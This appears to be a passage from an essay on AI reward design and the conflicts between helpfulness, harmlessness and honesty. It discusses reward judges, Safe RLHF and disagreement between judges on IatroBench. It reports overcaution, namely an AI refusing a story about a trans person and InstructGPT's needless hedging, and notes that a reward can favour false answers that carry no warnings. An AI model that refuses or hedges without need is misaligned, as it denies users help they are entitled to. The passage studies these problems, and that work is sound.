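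The judge also marks down safety warnings that the user did not ask for. In medicine, this could penalise the most important part of an answer, such as a warning about bleeding when the patient on warfarin asks only how much ibuprofen to take. The score measures unnecessary caution, not accuracy, so a false answer with no warnings could earn the full reward.

### Whether the conflict can be priced

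Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue that better rewards cannot settle these conflicts. Their title names the three aims that Anthropic researchers proposed for AI assistants. They object that developers leave these aims vague. Bai and colleagues, for example, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They also point out that refusing can itself do harm. A model's refusal to tell a story about a trans person, for example, implies that the subject is improper.

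Scoring helpfulness and harm separately makes each judgement clearer, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that it leaves open how much weight each should have. They think users and their representatives should help decide this, through institutions as well as technical design.

Their criticism of honesty as an aim is less convincing. They argue that a model cannot inspect its own workings, so "I'm not sure" is only likely text and not a reliable sign of its confidence. That fits InstructGPT's needless hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin. But the FactTune results suggest that models have some usable information about what they know, even if their wording often doesn't reflect it.

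The work on separate rewards suggests, in reply to the wider critique, that developers can measure these conflicts and set an explicit penalty for harm. Safe RLHF adjusts that penalty until average harm meets a stated limit, which others can examine and challenge. A single reward model leaves the same trade-off implicit. Using separate rewards answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about who decides, because somebody still has to choose the limit and tell labellers what counts as harm.

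Estimating any loss of accuracy from safety training also requires judges who agree on what they are measuring. In *IatroBench*, the two scoring methods hardly agreed on which answers contained a harmful omission. A developer using the stricter method would train a model to give patients more specific advice, while one using the lenient method would see little to correct.
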